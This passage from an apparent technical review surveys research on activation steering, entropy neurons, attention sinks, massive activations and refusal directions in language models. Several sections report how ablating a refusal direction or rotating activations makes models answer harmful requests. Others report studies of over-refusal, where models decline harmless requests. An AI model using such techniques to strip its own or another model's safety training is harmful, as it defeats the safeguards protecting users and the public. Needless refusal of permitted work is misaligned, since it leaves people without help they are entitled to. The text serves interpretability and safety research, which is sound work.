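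Some side effects of a large dose do not come from rescaling. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* first analyses an idealised model with no normalisation, in which steering changes each token's score by a constant amount per unit of α. Even in this model, the error on the training text rises with α² for small doses. Most tokens also become more likely and then less likely as α grows, because some other token's score is rising faster. Since the probability of a single word can rise and fall without any change in gain, a dose test on real text should compare two fixed answers, whose log-odds would follow a straight line if steering changed each score at a constant rate.

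### Entropy neurons: gain control inside the model

Language models use the same division to adjust their own confidence. At the last step, the model multiplies the normalised stream by the unembedding matrix W_U to produce one score, or logit, for every token. If a neuron in the final MLP writes a vector that W_U maps almost to zero, it contributes almost nothing to any logit directly. But it makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation multiplies all the logits by a factor k below 1.

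Raising the sampling temperature has exactly this effect. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. With k = 0.45, the probabilities become 63%, 26% and 11%. The order is unchanged, but the probability is spread much more evenly across the three tokens.

Earlier researchers had found final-layer neurons with large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits, and named them entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.) Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They found that W_U maps about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream to nearly zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

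To test whether normalisation transmits the effect, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's error over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement while holding the divisor in the final LayerNorm fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it greatly reduced the effect, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B.

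Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ran a stronger test by removing the mechanism. They replaced the variable divisor in each of GPT-2's LayerNorms with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the originals. The entropy neurons kept their large weights and weak connection to the logits, but no variable divisor remained to transmit their effect.

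In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average values cut output entropy by over 3% and changed the error by only about 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither figure changed. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm showed a weaker form of the original effect, so fine-tuning explains only part of the effect's disappearance.

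Strong evidence supports the mechanism, but its practical importance is less certain. In GPT-2 XL, the same ablation moved confidence in the opposite direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training to follow instructions, which changes their confidence considerably. Both versions have mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. The comparison doesn't show whether the neurons activate differently after training.

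Entropy neurons are the clearest example of gain control in a language model, because they multiply the log-odds between any two tokens without favouring either. They also carry information about how confident to be, rather than which token comes next, which is close to what Dayan and Yu proposed for the brain's uncertainty signals. When a passage repeats earlier text, attention heads that detect the repetition influence these neurons, which make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging against confident mistakes. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help control when a model copies from its context.

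Stolfo and colleagues also found counterparts that act as a bias, which they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies. Those frequencies are a sensible default when the model has little other information.

An analysis that treats the divisor as fixed would miss the entropy neurons completely, and it can also be inaccurate for ordinary components. When Baroni and colleagues used this approach to estimate each attention head's direct effect on the correct token in GPT-2 Small, the average error was about half the size of the average effect.

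### Steering by angle

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, so some methods instead rotate the activation towards ŝ and keep its length, or norm, fixed. *Angular Steering* argues that this is the natural way to steer models with RMSNorm, because the next layer discards the length. Once the length is discarded, ordinary addition is equivalent to a rotation of less than 180 degrees, and ablation is equivalent to a rotation to exactly 90 degrees from ŝ.

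Steering reduces the original content of an activation even when its length is preserved. When s is perpendicular to h, the factor k is the cosine of the angle by which the activation turns. A 63-degree turn leaves the next layer with 0.45 of the original content, whether the experimenter adds a vector or rotates the activation. The two methods differ in the size of the steered activation relative to the outputs that later layers add to it.

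Rotation methods can also differ in which activations they rotate. Spherical Steering, which *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes, rotates an activation only if its direction is close enough to the opposite of the target. Many activations have the same length and the same angle to ŝ, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the one that disturbs other features least. The shortest rotation would produce that activation if features pointed evenly in all directions, but they cluster. In one Qwen model, accuracy on each of six benchmarks was lower when the disturbance was larger, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

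*Selective Steering* (2026) argues that keeping the length exactly constant is essential. According to its analysis, the formula from *Angular Steering* alters the length, and in its tests an exact rotation overcame refusals far more often than that formula. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) varied angle and length separately and reached a different conclusion.

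They describe an activation by its length ‖h‖ and by the cosine of its angle to ŝ, which they call the concept score. To give an activation a target score of γ without changing its length, they compute

h' = ‖h‖(γŝ + √(1 − γ²)·v)

where v is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to ŝ. For an activation that starts perpendicular to ŝ, a score of 0.7 requires about the same turn as adding a vector as long as the activation itself. They compared six methods.

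| Method | What it does | Keeps the length | Same final angle at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Adds αŝ | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | Adds αŝ, then restores the length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds as much of ŝ as each token needs to reach γ | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | Rotates each token to γ | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | Rotates each token by the same angle | Yes | No |
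| Scaled spherical steering | Rotates to γ, then multiplies the length by β | No | Yes |

The study covered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts came from four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. For each, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 256 pairs of examples and applied it three quarters of the way through the model.

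Before steering, simple classifiers, or probes, were trained to recognise the concepts from the activations. Probes on full activations were 58% to 93% accurate, depending on the model and the concept. Scaling every activation to length one changed the accuracy by less than a percentage point in every case. Probes given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%.

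Gemma's activation lengths at the last prompt token had a standard deviation equal to 53% of their mean, compared with 6–9% in the other models, yet they carried almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. For these concepts, then, the content is in the direction. The length may carry other information. A model's confidence is an obvious candidate, since entropy neurons work by changing the length, but the study did not probe for it.

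Aparin and Gaintseva fixed the angle and varied β to isolate the effect of length on steering. They measured task success and perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets.

| Target score γ | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1.0 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
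|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

At the strongest setting, making the activation 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and it helped in all 70 comparisons. This is good evidence against a strict rule that steering must preserve length. The effect matters less in practice, because a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly broken. At a score of 0.3, which already gives most of the benefit on the task, length made almost no difference.

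Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that angle controls the meaning of the intervention and length its stability. The data support this at moderate strengths. But at a score of 0.7, the task gain was 2.3 points with β = 0.9 and 4.8 points with β = 1.2, so changing the length also roughly doubled the intended effect. Perhaps the gain was larger only because the classifiers had more coherent text to score.

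The study attributes the better perplexity to a longer activation having more room for the original content alongside the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with RMSNorm, which gives the next layer the same input for any positive β. However, a longer activation does reduce the relative influence of the outputs that later layers add to it. If those layers respond badly to a heavily steered input, reducing their influence should help. The study did not test this second explanation, under which β would crudely control how much the last quarter of the model contributes.

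The other comparisons show that length explains only some of the differences between methods. Matched addition and spherical steering produce the same angle at every token, but matched addition lets the activation grow, and it did much less damage at high strength. Yet plain addition and rescaled addition also differ only in length, and they performed almost identically. Fixed rotation was much worse than rescaled addition at high strength, even though both preserve length.

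How the steering effect is distributed across tokens probably matters here. In Llama and Qwen models, massive activations can make the first token's activation vector far longer than the rest. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 turns a vector of length 10 by 63 degrees but one of length 1,000 by only about 1 degree. Ordinary steering therefore barely turns the first token's vector, while methods that impose an angle turn it along with the rest.

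Aparin and Gaintseva measured average success and fluency. They did not test gain, which is how steeply the model's response rises with the evidence in its input. Their results locate the content of three concepts and show that length affects how well the model functions, but they do not show that a steering vector changes the model's sensitivity to those concepts.

### Multiplying instead of adding

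A more direct way to change gain is to multiply activations that the model already produces. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, compared the two operations:

h' = h + βv (addition), and h' = h(1 + βa) (scaling)

Here h can be the output of an attention or MLP layer at one token, and β sets the overall strength. For each location, the researchers learned either a vector v for addition or a single number a for scaling. In GPT-2 XL, steering the residual stream after each of 48 layers for a 19-token prompt takes 1,459,200 numbers with addition and 912 with scaling.

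In both tasks, GPT-2 models had to choose between two answers. In one, a prompt falsely stated that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asked for the capital, with Berlin and Paris as the two options. In the other, the model had to work out who received a book. A good intervention had to switch the answer in either direction, leave unrelated tokens unaffected and change as few locations as possible.

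Scaling matched addition on the first two criteria, and each method supplied about half of the best compromises between them. Scaling supplied about 85% of the best compromises between switching the answer and changing few locations. Addition was generally better at switching answers on the training prompts, but its performance dropped more on new ones, probably because it had many more numbers to fit. The vectors also pointed in different directions each time the researchers learned them, as we would expect from Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about equivalent vectors.

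Scaling suits these tasks because the model already has both answers available and only needs to change their relative weight. Scaling cannot add content that is absent, so if nothing in a layer's output relates to weddings, no multiple of that output will produce the wedding vector's effect. Scaling the whole stream at one token also does little, because normalisation removes any positive factor before the next layer processes it. Scaling one component's output avoids this problem because it changes that component's share of the sum.

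Other methods scale smaller parts of the model. *ASGuard* (2025), a defence against attempts to bypass a model's safety training, learns a separate factor for each channel of selected attention heads. It can then build these factors into the heads' output weights, which avoids adding computation when the model runs. *H-Neurons* (2025) multiplies the activations of neurons associated with hallucination by factors between 0 and 3. One neuron adds so little to the stream's length that its contribution changes almost in proportion to the factor, without the broad rescaling that a long steering vector causes.

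*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies both operations to the same neurons, multiplying their activations by 1 + α or adding α to them. As with the neuron that prefers vertical bars, only multiplication widens the gap between strong and weak responses.

Multiplying a neuron's activation does not always change the gain of the model's behaviour. If the activation is 2 on every prompt, doubling it adds 2 on every prompt, which is the same as adding a constant bias. Scaling can make a model more sensitive to harm only through components whose activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and an experimenter can check for that difference before choosing what to scale.

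## Attention sinks and massive activations as constant signals

Some of a language model's internal signals hardly change from one prompt to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, one channel of the residual stream has a value of about 2,557 at the first token, with a standard deviation of 141 across 100 long texts, while the median activation is about 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues named such values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). The tokens that carry them are usually also attention sinks, meaning later tokens attend to them heavily regardless of what they mean.

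A value that never changes can't carry information about the input, so attention sinks and massive activations are good candidates for regulatory signals. It is less obvious what they regulate, because the amount of attention each head gives the sink token varies even though the token itself is nearly constant.

### How a sink turns a head down

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes a widely discussed explanation that the surplus attention goes to a token that carries little information. This does no harm if the head copies almost nothing from that token.

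Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output into the part that comes from sink tokens and the part that comes from all the others. Let v_u be what the head would copy from position u, s the position of a single sink, and a the attention that the current token gives it. Then

output = a·v_s + (1 − a)·c

where c is the output the head would have produced without the sink. Attention to the sink therefore has two effects. It multiplies everything the head copies from other tokens by 1 − a, which is a gain, and it adds a multiple of v_s, which acts as a bias if v_s is constant.

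Suppose a head can attend to two ordinary tokens and a sink. The tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and values of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the sink has a value of (0.2, 0.2).

| Sink's score | Attention to the sink (a) | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| No sink | 0 | (2.92, 1.08) |
| 0 | 0.09 | (2.68, 1.00) |
| 2 | 0.42 | (1.77, 0.71) |
| 5 | 0.94 | (0.37, 0.26) |

In the last row, the two ordinary tokens contribute only 6% as much as they did originally, although their proportions are the same. The sink's fixed value now makes up about half of the larger number and most of the smaller one.

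The sink's score can be the same on every prompt and still produce a gain that varies. If z is that score and L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores, then

1 − a = σ(L − z)

This is the sigmoid from the refusal example, with −z as the bias. In the table L is 2.3, so a sink score of 5 keeps the head's output close to zero. If a third token with a score of 8 appears, L rises to 8.0 and the output reaches 95% of what it would be without the sink. A constant sink score thus sets a threshold, and the head's output stays small unless some token's score exceeds it.

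Real sinks fit this picture fairly well. With the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the two sinks, "Summer" and the first full stop, added almost the same vector at every later position. The pattern was very similar on other inputs. Several studies have also found that the values copied from sink tokens are much smaller than those copied from other tokens.

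### Removing the signal and fixing its value

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model depends on variation in its massive activations. At the layer where these activations first appear, the researchers either set them to zero or replaced them with their average over many texts.

| Change to massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
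|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing only four massive activations destroyed the smaller model's performance, while zeroing four activations of ordinary size had no effect. Fixing the four massive activations at their averages also had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses them as constants, because averaging removes any information their small variations might hold.

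The location of massive activations can still depend on the text. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, but Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar sink positions in models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use such tokens because those tokens have little meaning to overwrite.

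### Where the constants come from

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the sudden appearance of massive activations to one layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation looks ordinary until layer 7, where normalisation and the MLP together make it hundreds of times larger. Later layers add comparatively little to it, so its length and direction stay almost the same through the middle of the model and across different prompts.

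The MLPs in these models can produce such a jump because, unlike the simplest kind, they multiply two readings of the same input:

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and suppresses large negative ones. When both readings grow in proportion to the input, their product grows with its square.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that certain early MLPs amplify one direction in this way, and that a few late layers cancel the result by writing the opposite values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way on every prompt, and it nearly always points in the amplified direction. In seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

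Normalisation then turns the huge values into a constant input for attention. If two channels hold 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest are near 0.2, dividing by the root-mean-square shrinks the rest to almost zero. The token's original meaning effectively disappears, so each head computes nearly the same key for it on every prompt.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger for massive activations to a single channel in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 of the MLP's input was about 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. When the researchers fed the MLP random numbers, it produced massive activations if the largest number was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two other channels. They identified a corresponding channel in five other models.

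Mao and colleagues' account partly conflicts with that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who derived the squared growth by treating SiLU as leaving its input unchanged. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in LLaMA-2-7B, the main example in the earlier analysis, but not in the other five models they studied. The two accounts disagree about the algebra inside the MLP, but in both, a few MLP weights amplify a narrow feature of the input into a nearly fixed vector.

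Sinks form differently in GPT-2. A head computes its query, the vector it compares with each key, by adding a learned constant b_Q to a vector computed from the current token. The score for position u therefore includes the term b_Q·k_u, where k_u is that position's key, and this term is the same whichever token is attending. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) showed that the term is unusually large for the first position because the first layer's MLP transforms the vector that marks this position into one that lines up with b_Q in most heads.

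They checked this by editing the model and measuring how much attention the second half of a text gave the first position. Normally it was 56%. Removing b_Q lowered it to 25%, and giving the first token the second position's marker lowered it to 2%. Erasing the first token's own embedding had no effect, so the sink doesn't depend on which token comes first. But many models without b_Q also have strong sinks, so a method for removing sinks from one model may fail on another, even if the sinks serve the same purpose in both.

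### Separating massive activations from sinks

Shi and colleagues treat attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two are separable and work at different scales. In their view, massive activations act globally by creating a nearly constant vector that many layers can use like a stored parameter, while each sink acts locally by changing the output of a particular head.

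The evidence comes from Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch with one design choice changed at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are in the model.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalises each layer's outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but normalises inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
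| Replaces normalisation with a squashing function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard design, training loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The middle three designs had far smaller activations but many sinks. The squashing function, dynamic tanh, acts on each channel separately, so one huge value can't push the others towards zero. The model with this function still used the first token as a sink, but in a different way. The last model had activations ten times larger than usual but few sinks.

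These results show that attention sinks and massive activations can each occur without the other. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that sinks follow massive activations in existing models, since a model may rely on massive activations when its design makes them convenient. Mao and colleagues found some evidence of this dependence in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Pushing channel 894 far enough in the wrong direction removed the massive activations, and the first token's average share of attention fell from 0.89 to 0.46. Part of that 0.46 is unavoidable, because the earliest tokens have few others to attend to.

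The last row of the table also suggests a purpose for sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks let some heads concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant text. This ability is more useful to a model that has to predict words after only a short context.

### Giving the model a bias or a gate

If attention sinks exist to provide something the architecture lacks, supplying it directly should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra key k′ and value v′ in each attention head, which were learned in training and fixed afterwards. The model had no massive activations and performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a similar learned sink, and their real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations.

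The experiment replaces the constant token but leaves the variable attention in place. The attention a head gives k′ depends on the current token's query, so the learned sink can still strengthen or weaken the head's output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models needed only a constant bias.

Experiments with gates separate the two. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output Y of attention by a learned gate:

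Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where X is the current token's normalised activation and W is a matrix of learned weights. A gate near zero silences a head directly. The researchers also trained a version whose gate was a learned constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later ran a similar comparison. The table gives the average attention to the first token for Qiu, Wang and colleagues' models, which had 15 billion parameters, and the sink ratio for the later ones.

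| Gate on the attention output | Attention to first token | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Depends on the current token, separate for each channel | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Depends on the current token, separate for each head | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Depends on the current token, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Constant | 36.4% | 41–44% |

The two sets of results agree closely. Most sinks remain when the gate is constant or treats all heads alike. They almost vanish only when the model can adjust each head separately according to the current token. This is the best evidence that sinks provide a variable gain and not just a bias.

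Another variant supports the same reading. When Qiu, Wang and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, attention to the first token stayed at 45.1%. The unrestricted gates averaged 0.12, so they scaled down most of the attention output most of the time.

The gates also lowered the perplexity of Qiu, Wang and colleagues' models from 6.03 to 5.76, but not all of that improvement comes from replacing sinks. A gate makes attention more expressive by adding a nonlinear step between two linear ones. The same gates barely changed perplexity in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models.

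### Constant channels at every token

Some channels hold large values at nearly every token, not just at the sinks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call these residual sinks and argue that they do for RMSNorm what attention sinks do for softmax. A large value in one channel makes normalisation divide all the others by a larger number. In one of their models, the learned scale that RMSNorm then applies was as low as 0.004 for the outlier channel and close to 1 for most others. The outlier therefore shrinks the rest of the activation and is then almost eliminated itself, much like the output of an entropy neuron.

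A residual sink could also make a model less sensitive to the side effects of steering. When a perpendicular steering vector of length 20 is added to an activation of length 10, normalisation shrinks the original content to 0.45 of its unsteered size. If the activation also contains a constant outlier of 30, its length is already 31.6, and the same vector increases it only to 37.4. The original content is then 0.85 of its unsteered size after normalisation.

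To test whether models need this rescaling, Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters. Training failed when they capped residual activations at 100, and a cap of 1,000 slightly raised the final error. Replacing RMSNorm with dynamic tanh raised the error substantially, from 1.96 to 2.22. Adding a gate after RMSNorm in models that already had gated attention reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the error.

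The result for dynamic tanh conflicts with that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose model performed equally well with and without dynamic tanh. Different learning rates may explain the conflict. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but their dynamic tanh version was stable only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0003, where instability would matter less. On this explanation, large outliers mainly help models train quickly and stably, and a trained model may not need them to represent information.

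The experiments do not show that residual sinks vary the gain from token to token. An outlier with the same value everywhere would contribute a constant to RMSNorm's division, and the model could store that constant in its weights. A learned scale placed before RMSNorm did remove much of the need for large activations, reducing the largest from 2,800 to 640.

### Content, gain and dose

The three tests give different answers for the sink token and for the attention it receives.

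By the content test, the massive activation is one of the clearest examples in a language model of a signal without content, since replacing it with its average changes nothing. The attention weight a, however, varies with the input. It reflects how well the current token's query matches the sink compared with everything else in the context, so it carries information about whether the head has found something relevant. Like the dopamine signal, it can carry information and regulate at the same time.

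The attention weight also does better on the gain test, because 1 − a multiplies whatever the head copies from other tokens. But this gain applies only to a single head, and making the model more sensitive to the harmfulness of a request would require changing the heads that carry evidence of harm. None of these studies plots a behaviour against graded evidence at different levels of sink attention.

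The massive activation works more like a switch than a graded signal. When Mao and colleagues varied channel 894, which normally has a value of 8.8, the first token's share of attention stayed near 0.89 for every value they tried from −2.5 to 25. At lower values it dropped abruptly, then levelled off below −7.5. There was no inverted U and hardly any graded response. Normalisation probably explains the flat part, since once a token's largest values dominate, increasing them further barely changes the input to attention. Similarly, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, its largest activation tripled to 12,275 but its sink ratio fell.

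### Attempts to steer through the sink

There is little evidence on steering behaviour through attention sinks. The most direct attempt, *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026), uses the sink to carry content. It starts from the observation that a model's attention to its instructions fades as it writes, while its attention to the first token does not. *SinkTrack* therefore inserts information from the prompt or an image into the first token, so that later tokens keep receiving it.

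Their first version replaced the first token's value vector with an average of that information, and the model produced meaningless text. The numerical example suggests why. If the sink's value changes from (0.2, 0.2) to (3, 3), the output of a head with 94% of its attention on the sink changes from (0.37, 0.26) to about (3.0, 2.9). Heads that should write almost nothing would then write a large vector at every position.

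Blending the information with the first token's original activation worked better. In the final version, the first token attends to the prompt or image at every fifth layer, and the other tokens are processed normally. Compared with step-by-step prompting, the method raised average accuracy on four tests involving images from 60% to 70% in one Qwen model, but only from 65.8% to 66.4% in Gemma3-12B. The results show that a sink can broadcast content, but the experiments didn't test whether changing a sink can regulate a behaviour.

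Shi and colleagues come closer, although they set out to improve performance, not to steer. From the layer where massive activations arise, they zero some of the first token's channels before it enters attention, starting with those RMSNorm weights most heavily. This weakens the sink without eliminating it. They applied the method to a Qwen3-4B model they had fine-tuned for safety. XSTest measures over-refusal, and higher scores are better. Sorry-Bench contains harmful requests, and lower scores are safer. The last column comes from a separate copy of the model, fine-tuned to follow instructions.

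| Channels masked | XSTest | Sorry-Bench | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 3.2 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 67.2 | 3.2 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 67.8 | 3.5 | 64.9 |
| 50% | 73.8 | 3.3 | 64.7 |
| 70% | 74.0 | 2.7 | 64.6 |
| 100% | 79.8 | 3.0 | 37.9 |

The highest XSTest score means little because masking every channel badly damaged the other copy of the model. The results at 50% and 70% are more interesting because over-refusal fell while general ability held steady.

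A rough calculation can compare this result with a simple bias against refusing. If every XSTest error is a needless refusal, masking half the channels reduced the log-odds of refusal by about 0.36. The same shift on harmful requests would have raised the Sorry-Bench score from 3.2 to about 4.5, but the score rose only to 3.3. This looks slightly more like better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests than like a simple bias against refusing. But a difference of one point could reflect a handful of prompts, and the two benchmarks may respond differently to the same shift. Masking also changes what every later head reads from the first token, so the result doesn't identify which heads affect refusal.

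A more direct experiment would change the sink's score in selected heads and measure the log-odds of refusal on requests of graded harmfulness. In the earlier example, lowering that score from 5 to 4 would raise the share of content that the head passes on from 6% to 16% when the match is weak, and from 95% to 98% when it is strong. The edit would add the same constant to the score on every prompt, but its effect would depend on the input.

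## Refusal: many directions, one shift in behaviour

Most recent work on refusal starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and computed a difference-in-means vector for each from harmful and harmless instructions. Adding the vector made the models refuse ordinary requests. For instance, a Gemma model refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. When the direction was removed, models that normally refused nearly all harmful requests answered many of them.

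The yoga reply has two possible explanations, so this result doesn't settle what the vector carries. The vector may have pushed the model towards refusing, and the model then made up a reason. Or it may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, in which case refusing was the normal response. The contrast used to compute the vector can't separate these explanations, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused.

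### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, for example when asked to transcribe a recording or describe their childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of prompt. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last category comes from XSTest, which combines harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Each direction is the average activation on 32 prompts that call for refusal minus the average on 32 harmless prompts.

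In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. The extremes are 0.92 for hate speech and crime, and −0.06 for XSTest and incomplete requests. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category have cosines above 0.95.

The typical cosine probably overstates how much the directions have in common. Joad and colleagues computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting an average taken over harmless prompts from the same pool. If the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 even if the refused prompts share nothing special. The XSTest direction avoids this problem because it has its own harmless prompts. Its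 cosine with the direction for crime is still 0.72, so the safety categories share something. Its cosines with the directions for the four non-safety categories are between −0.06 and 0.24.

### Refusal and over-refusal rise together

Joad and colleagues tested every direction on the same 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50 of each and answered the rest. The table gives results for seven of the directions in Gemma at the main steering strength. The last column gives the most common type of refusal on a separate set of harmful prompts.

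| Category behind the direction | Cosine with general safety direction | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | Harm or illegality (100%) |
| Crime | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | Harm or illegality (88%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 100% | 100% | Harm or illegality (100%) |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.31 | 96% | 93% | Inability (92%) |
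| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 98% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 100% | 97% | Inability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 92% | 94% | Request unclear (76%) |

Every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 10 of the 11 directions raised the rates of both correct and needless refusals to at least 85%. The exception in both models was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Overall accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout, because each extra correct refusal came with roughly one needless refusal.

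This matches the sigmoid example, in which a bias raised the refusal rate for both kinds of request. A pure gain would have left both rates near 50% on this test set, because it only makes the model's more likely response even more likely. A vector that helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have raised refusal and lowered over-refusal. None of the 11 directions produced either pattern in Gemma at this strength.

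Differences are hard to see when rates are near 100%, so weaker doses are more informative. Joad and colleagues tested weaker doses in two sweeps in Gemma, one with the difference-in-means directions and one with directions from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For the second sweep, they averaged the directions of the ten features most associated with refusal in each category. The table shows results averaged over all 11 categories, and its last column is the difference between the log-odds of the two averages.

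| Source of the directions | Strength | Refusal | Over-refusal | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 10 | 94% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Difference in means | 30 | 96% | 55% | 3.0 |
| Difference in means | 60 | 99% | 86% | 2.6 |
| Autoencoder features | 10 | 62% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 30 | 75% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Autoencoder features | 60 | 95% | 91% | 0.7 |

If the vectors increased the gain, the distance in the last column should grow with the dose. With the autoencoder directions, it rises slightly and then stays the same. Between the weakest and strongest doses, the log-odds of refusal rise by 2.5 for harmful requests and by 2.3 for harmless ones, which is close to the equal shift a bias produces.

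With the difference-in-means directions, the distance shrinks over the sweep. Normalisation could cause this loss of sensitivity, because adding a long vector weakens the evidence already in the stream. But the final value of 2.6 depends heavily on the roughly 1% of harmful requests that the model still answered. The over-refusal rate of 23% at the weakest dose is also hard to reconcile with a starting rate of 50%, so the trend within the sweep is more trustworthy than a comparison with the unsteered model.

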